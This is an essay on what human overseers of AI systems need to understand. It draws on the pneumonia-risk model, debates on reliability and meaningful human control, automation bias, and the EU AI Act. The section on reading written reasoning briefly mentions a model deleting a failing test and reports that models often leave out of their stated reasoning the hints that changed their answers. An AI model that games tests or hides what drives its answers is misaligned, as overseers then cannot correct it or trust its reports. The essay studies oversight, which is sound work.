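An overseer checks a system's answers, and may also have to stop the system, notice a fault, find its cause, repair it, and take responsibility for the results. People who disagree about whether an overseer must understand the system often have different tasks in mind.

### What each task requires

| Task | What the overseer must know |
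|---|---|
| Stop the system | How to stop it, and what will happen when it stops |
| Reject an output | Enough about the case to see that the output is wrong |
| Notice a fault | What correct outputs would look like over many cases |
| Find the cause | Which part of the system, its data or its use produces the fault |
| Repair it | What else the repair will change |
| Answer for the result | What justified relying on the system in this case |

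A train passenger can pull the emergency handle without knowing how the brakes work, though if the train is on fire in a tunnel, she should wait until it is out. Some systems can't be stopped in time. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that nobody is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading, and that a weapon that selects its own targets may be out of its operator's range.

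They also describe a security program that flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator looks at the video, sees no weapon and rejects the warning. She can do this without knowing why the program made the mistake. A doctor using a program that gives a patient an 8% chance of dying is worse placed, because she has nothing similar to look at, and the figure could be right whether the patient lives or dies.

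An overseer can sometimes work around a fault without finding its cause. A bank that notices its program rejects every applicant from one town can send those applications to a clerk. But until someone finds the cause, the bank won't know which other applicants the program treats unfairly.

The rejected applicants may also ask the bank to answer for its decisions. Müller (2025) argues in *Deep opacity in AI* that someone who asks why a bank refused her a credit card wants reasons that would justify the refusal, not just a list of causes. The bank can supply its reasons if it has kept them secret, but if even its analysts don't know them, it can justify only its decision to rely on the system, perhaps by pointing to the system's good record.

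### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate model was a neural network. On one dataset it scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

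The researchers also trained a less accurate program that produced rules people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma are *less* likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that when the team asked the project's doctors about the rule, they said they considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would deny asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

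To see the fault, a doctor had to know what the program had learnt about asthma, which she could read in a single rule. She also had to know how hospitals treat people with asthma and realise that using the model would change that treatment. She didn't need to know how the program had found the rule.

Outcome data alone would not have exposed the fault. In one of the project's data sets, the researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. Both groups had received the usual care, so a model scored better on the test if it had learnt that asthma lowers the risk, as Caruana (2022) points out. More such data would only have confirmed the pattern. To discover the danger from outcomes, someone would have had to send patients with asthma home and count the deaths, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.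 Records of each patient's treatment might have helped, but only if enough patients with asthma had gone without intensive care.

Caruana adds that an insurance company could use the same model uncorrected, because the company wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually receive. So whether the rule is a fault depends on what people use the model for, and a test score doesn't show this.

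The researchers assumed that the neural network had learnt the asthma pattern too. They could have dealt with that, for example by retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else it had learnt. It might also have rated pregnant women as low risk because they too receive extra care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression instead, in which they could correct the weight for asthma by hand.

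Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a method that is both accurate and readable. It calculates the probability of death, *p*, from a sum of separate terms:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₄₆(*x*₄₆) + ten terms for pairs of facts

Here *b* is a baseline, and each *f* is a curve showing how one fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, raises or lowers the risk. A doctor can inspect each curve separately and redraw it if it is wrong. Suppose a typical patient has a 10% risk and the term for asthma is −0.3 (an invented figure). Asthma then lowers the risk to 7.6%. If the doctor changes the term to +0.3, asthma raises the risk to 13%.

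The new model had also learnt the asthma pattern. It predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease, a history of chest pain or heart disease too, probably because they also receive earlier and more intensive care. The 1990s team had missed these other patterns because the readable program had produced no rules about them. Caruana believes the neural network had learnt them, in which case the team was right to be cautious.

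A fault in a model can be hard to repair properly even when people can see it. A doctor may be confident that the term for asthma should be positive, but she can't work out from the data how large it should be if nearly all patients with asthma received intensive care. Caruana warns that removing asthma from the data does not solve the problem, presumably because a model can learn much the same pattern from related facts that the hospitals also recorded, such as wheezing.

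### Is a good record enough?

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that doctors should care more about whether a medical system works than about how it works. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood (reported in Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023, *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*). London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because a less accurate system may lead to deaths.

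The comparison with aspirin works only if the system has a good record in the use people intend for it. Doctors tested aspirin by giving it to people in pain. The pneumonia network's record came from predicting deaths among patients whose treatment doctors had already chosen, but the hospital wanted to use it to decide how to treat patients. Someone who shares London's view can accept this and ask for a trial of the intended use. But a trial could show fewer deaths overall even if more patients with asthma died, and researchers who had not seen the rule might not think to count those patients separately.

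Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate diagnosis does not by itself make a patient healthier. Patients benefit only if doctors respond well to it, and doctors may ignore a system they can't interpret. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore lead to better health. This may be true of some systems, but the way to find out is to compare patients' health under both, which would give each system a record of health outcomes. So the objection is more a reason for London to use records of patients' health than a reason to think no record could be enough.

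Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend a broader version of the same position. They write about computer simulations whose steps nobody can survey, and argue that people are justified in believing the results if the process that produces them is reliable. They give four sources of evidence for reliability:

1. verification and validation, or testing whether the program calculates correctly and whether its results fit the world;
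2. robustness analysis, or testing whether the results hold when the assumptions change;
3. a history of successes and failures;
4. expert knowledge.

A good record is only one of the grounds for judging a system reliable, and expert knowledge is another. If the doctors' knowledge of asthma counts as expert knowledge, the pneumonia network was not reliable enough for deciding admissions, however well it scored.

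Paul Humphreys objected that a rare error can be so serious that people should stop calling a system reliable, even if its error rate has hardly changed. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of face recognition software that nearly always identifies the right suspect but once identifies an innocent person. It also discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. The rocket's navigation software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Ariane 5 flew differently, and one of its speed readings was too large for the space the program had set aside for it.

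Durán answers that such errors occur when one of the indicators of reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. The Ariane 5 engineers could have found the error by formal verification, a mathematical check of whether a program does what its specification requires. This is a reasonable defence of reliability, but it gives less importance to a system's record of past success. To know that Ariane 4's successes were no longer good evidence, someone had to understand how the new rocket's flight differed.

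A track record is also weak evidence about rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses on average, it has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 uses without a failure, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.905. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, one would need about 30,000 uses without a failure, and would still have to assume that future cases will resemble past ones.

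### Control by people who understand the system

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven think responsible use requires more than reliability. Their account of "meaningful human control", which Ratti summarises, grew out of a debate about who is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something wrong. Their first condition, *tracking*, requires that the system demonstrably respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Their second, *tracing*, requires a connection between how the system reaches decisions and the technical and moral understanding of at least some of the people involved.

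The pneumonia network did badly on both. It responded to how often similar patients had died, whereas the reason to admit patients is that they need care. Nobody understood its decisions well enough to say which patients it would endanger. The readable program had learnt the same dangerous rule, but the researchers and doctors could work out why and remove the rule.

The best argument for these conditions is that a person may have the final say and still be unable to use it. Wood and Rebera note that such a person may understand the system poorly, be too slow to step in, or trust its output too readily. If she approves whatever appears on the screen, holding her responsible for the result seems unfair, and her presence makes nobody safer.

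Someone who agrees with London can reply that these conditions would rule out many effective systems, because nobody fully understands a large neural network. But tracing does not require anyone to follow every calculation. Ratti, who adapts both conditions to scientific research, also treats control as a matter of degree. A hospital could have some control over a network if its staff knew which kinds of patients it had misjudged in tests and why those patients were difficult to judge.

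A more serious problem is that the conditions allow one person to understand the system and another to make the decision. If an engineer knows that the model misjudges asthma but hasn't warned the doctor on duty, his understanding won't help her reject the output in time, though it may be enough to decide who is to blame afterwards.

### Enough understanding for the decision in hand

Wood and Rebera suggest that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgement and "minimal sufficient knowledge" of how the systems work. They emphasise training and character because they think no set of rules can cover everything that matters in a situation. Most of their examples are military. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier and still miss a reason not to shoot.

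In a separate article, *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) compares the overseer to a dog handler, who can't see what goes on in the dog's head but is clearly responsible for what happens when she uses it. Wood grants that machines differ from animals in many ways and offers this only as a starting point. The comparison fits some of the tasks well. An experienced handler can tell when her dog is confused and call it back, even if she doesn't know what confused it.

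The comparison with a dog handler works less well when a system changes suddenly. A handler's knowledge of her dog stays useful because the dog will behave much the same tomorrow, but a company can replace an AI model overnight. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses users who cannot say why a system now gives a different output for the same input. They may have learnt over months when to trust the system, and some of what they learnt is now out of date.

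Ferrario and Hatherley think it is enough for users to be able to identify the main reason for the difference, tell others about it and act on it, without a full account of the mechanism. A company that explained every update would bury the important changes among trivial ones, so they propose that it disclose only changes that pass a set threshold. The information also has to be in a form people can use, since a doctor treating an emergency can't stop to read technical documentation, even if it contains what she needs.

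The asthma rule is good evidence for this position, because the doctors needed to see only a small part of what the program had learnt. But the case also shows how partial understanding can fail, since the team could learn nothing about chest pain or heart disease from that rule. A person who understands one part of a system may not know which other parts matter for a given decision. The team responded by refusing to use the network at all, which was sensible when they had a readable alternative that was nearly as accurate on some of the data. The choice is harder when the opaque system is much better than any system people can understand.

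### Overseers who lose their skills

All three positions rely on people at some point, whether to judge the record, understand the system or decide about a particular case. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make people worse at these tasks. She was writing about operators of chemical plants and other industrial processes. Designers automate the routine work and leave operators to watch for trouble and take over when it comes. But operators lose manual skills they rarely practise, and without recent experience of running the plant, they find it harder to work out what has gone wrong. They may have to take over only in unusual situations, which require more skill than the routine work did.

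Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant had usually run it by hand before it was automated, so they had skills that their successors might never acquire. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish clinics may have become worse at spotting bowel growths that can turn into cancer after the clinics introduced AI to help find them. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of these patients before the clinics introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors were experienced, so this suggests that even established skills can decline within months. However, the researchers did not assign patients or clinics at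 random, and other changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the difference.

People can also fail to use a skill they still have. In a study published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience helped radiologists reject wrong ratings, but not reliably. The programmers who checked a chatbot's code only superficially may have had a related problem.

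### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many recent language models write out a series of steps before answering. An overseer, or a second model working for her, can read these steps and look for signs of trouble. For example, if a model writes that it will delete a test because the program keeps failing it, she can stop the model before it does so, and she has a good idea of the cause.

The steps may not show everything that influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but the result shows why an overseer shouldn't assume that all is well just because the written reasoning shows no problem. Reasoning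 that does reveal a problem is more useful, though she may still have to test the explanation, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. An overseer who has learnt to rely on one model's reasoning therefore has to check whether she can still rely on the next model's. Ferrario and Hatherley describe this problem for updates in general.

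### Oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a law of 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
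- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements cover stopping a system, rejecting an output and noticing a fault. Article 14 does not require the overseer to find the cause of a fault or repair it. Other parts of the Act assign that work mainly to the provider. The phrase about capacities and limitations is closest to the second position, but the qualification "appropriate and proportionate" allows for the partial understanding that Wood and Rebera defend.

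The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that a gap will remain, because a company has to have a system reassessed only after a "substantial modification", but smaller updates can also change how far users should rely on it.

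Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, objected to such rules in a 2022 article that surveyed 41 policies on human oversight. He argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect. They often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and sometimes override it when it is right. Worse, he thought, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and lets them blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

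The mammogram experiment supports the first part of his objection. Article 14 requires companies to make it possible for people to stay aware of automation bias, but telling radiologists to stay aware of it may not be enough to overcome it. The objection applies more to some tasks than others, however. The security operator who can see on video that a man is unarmed has a much better chance of correcting the program than a clerk who sees only a risk score.

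Green wants an agency that plans to use an algorithm to justify the choice beforehand and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. A hospital with a pneumonia model, for example, would test doctors and the model together, including on patients for whom the model is known to be wrong, to see how often the doctors correct it. Someone would still have to know that the model is wrong about patients with asthma in order to include them in the test.
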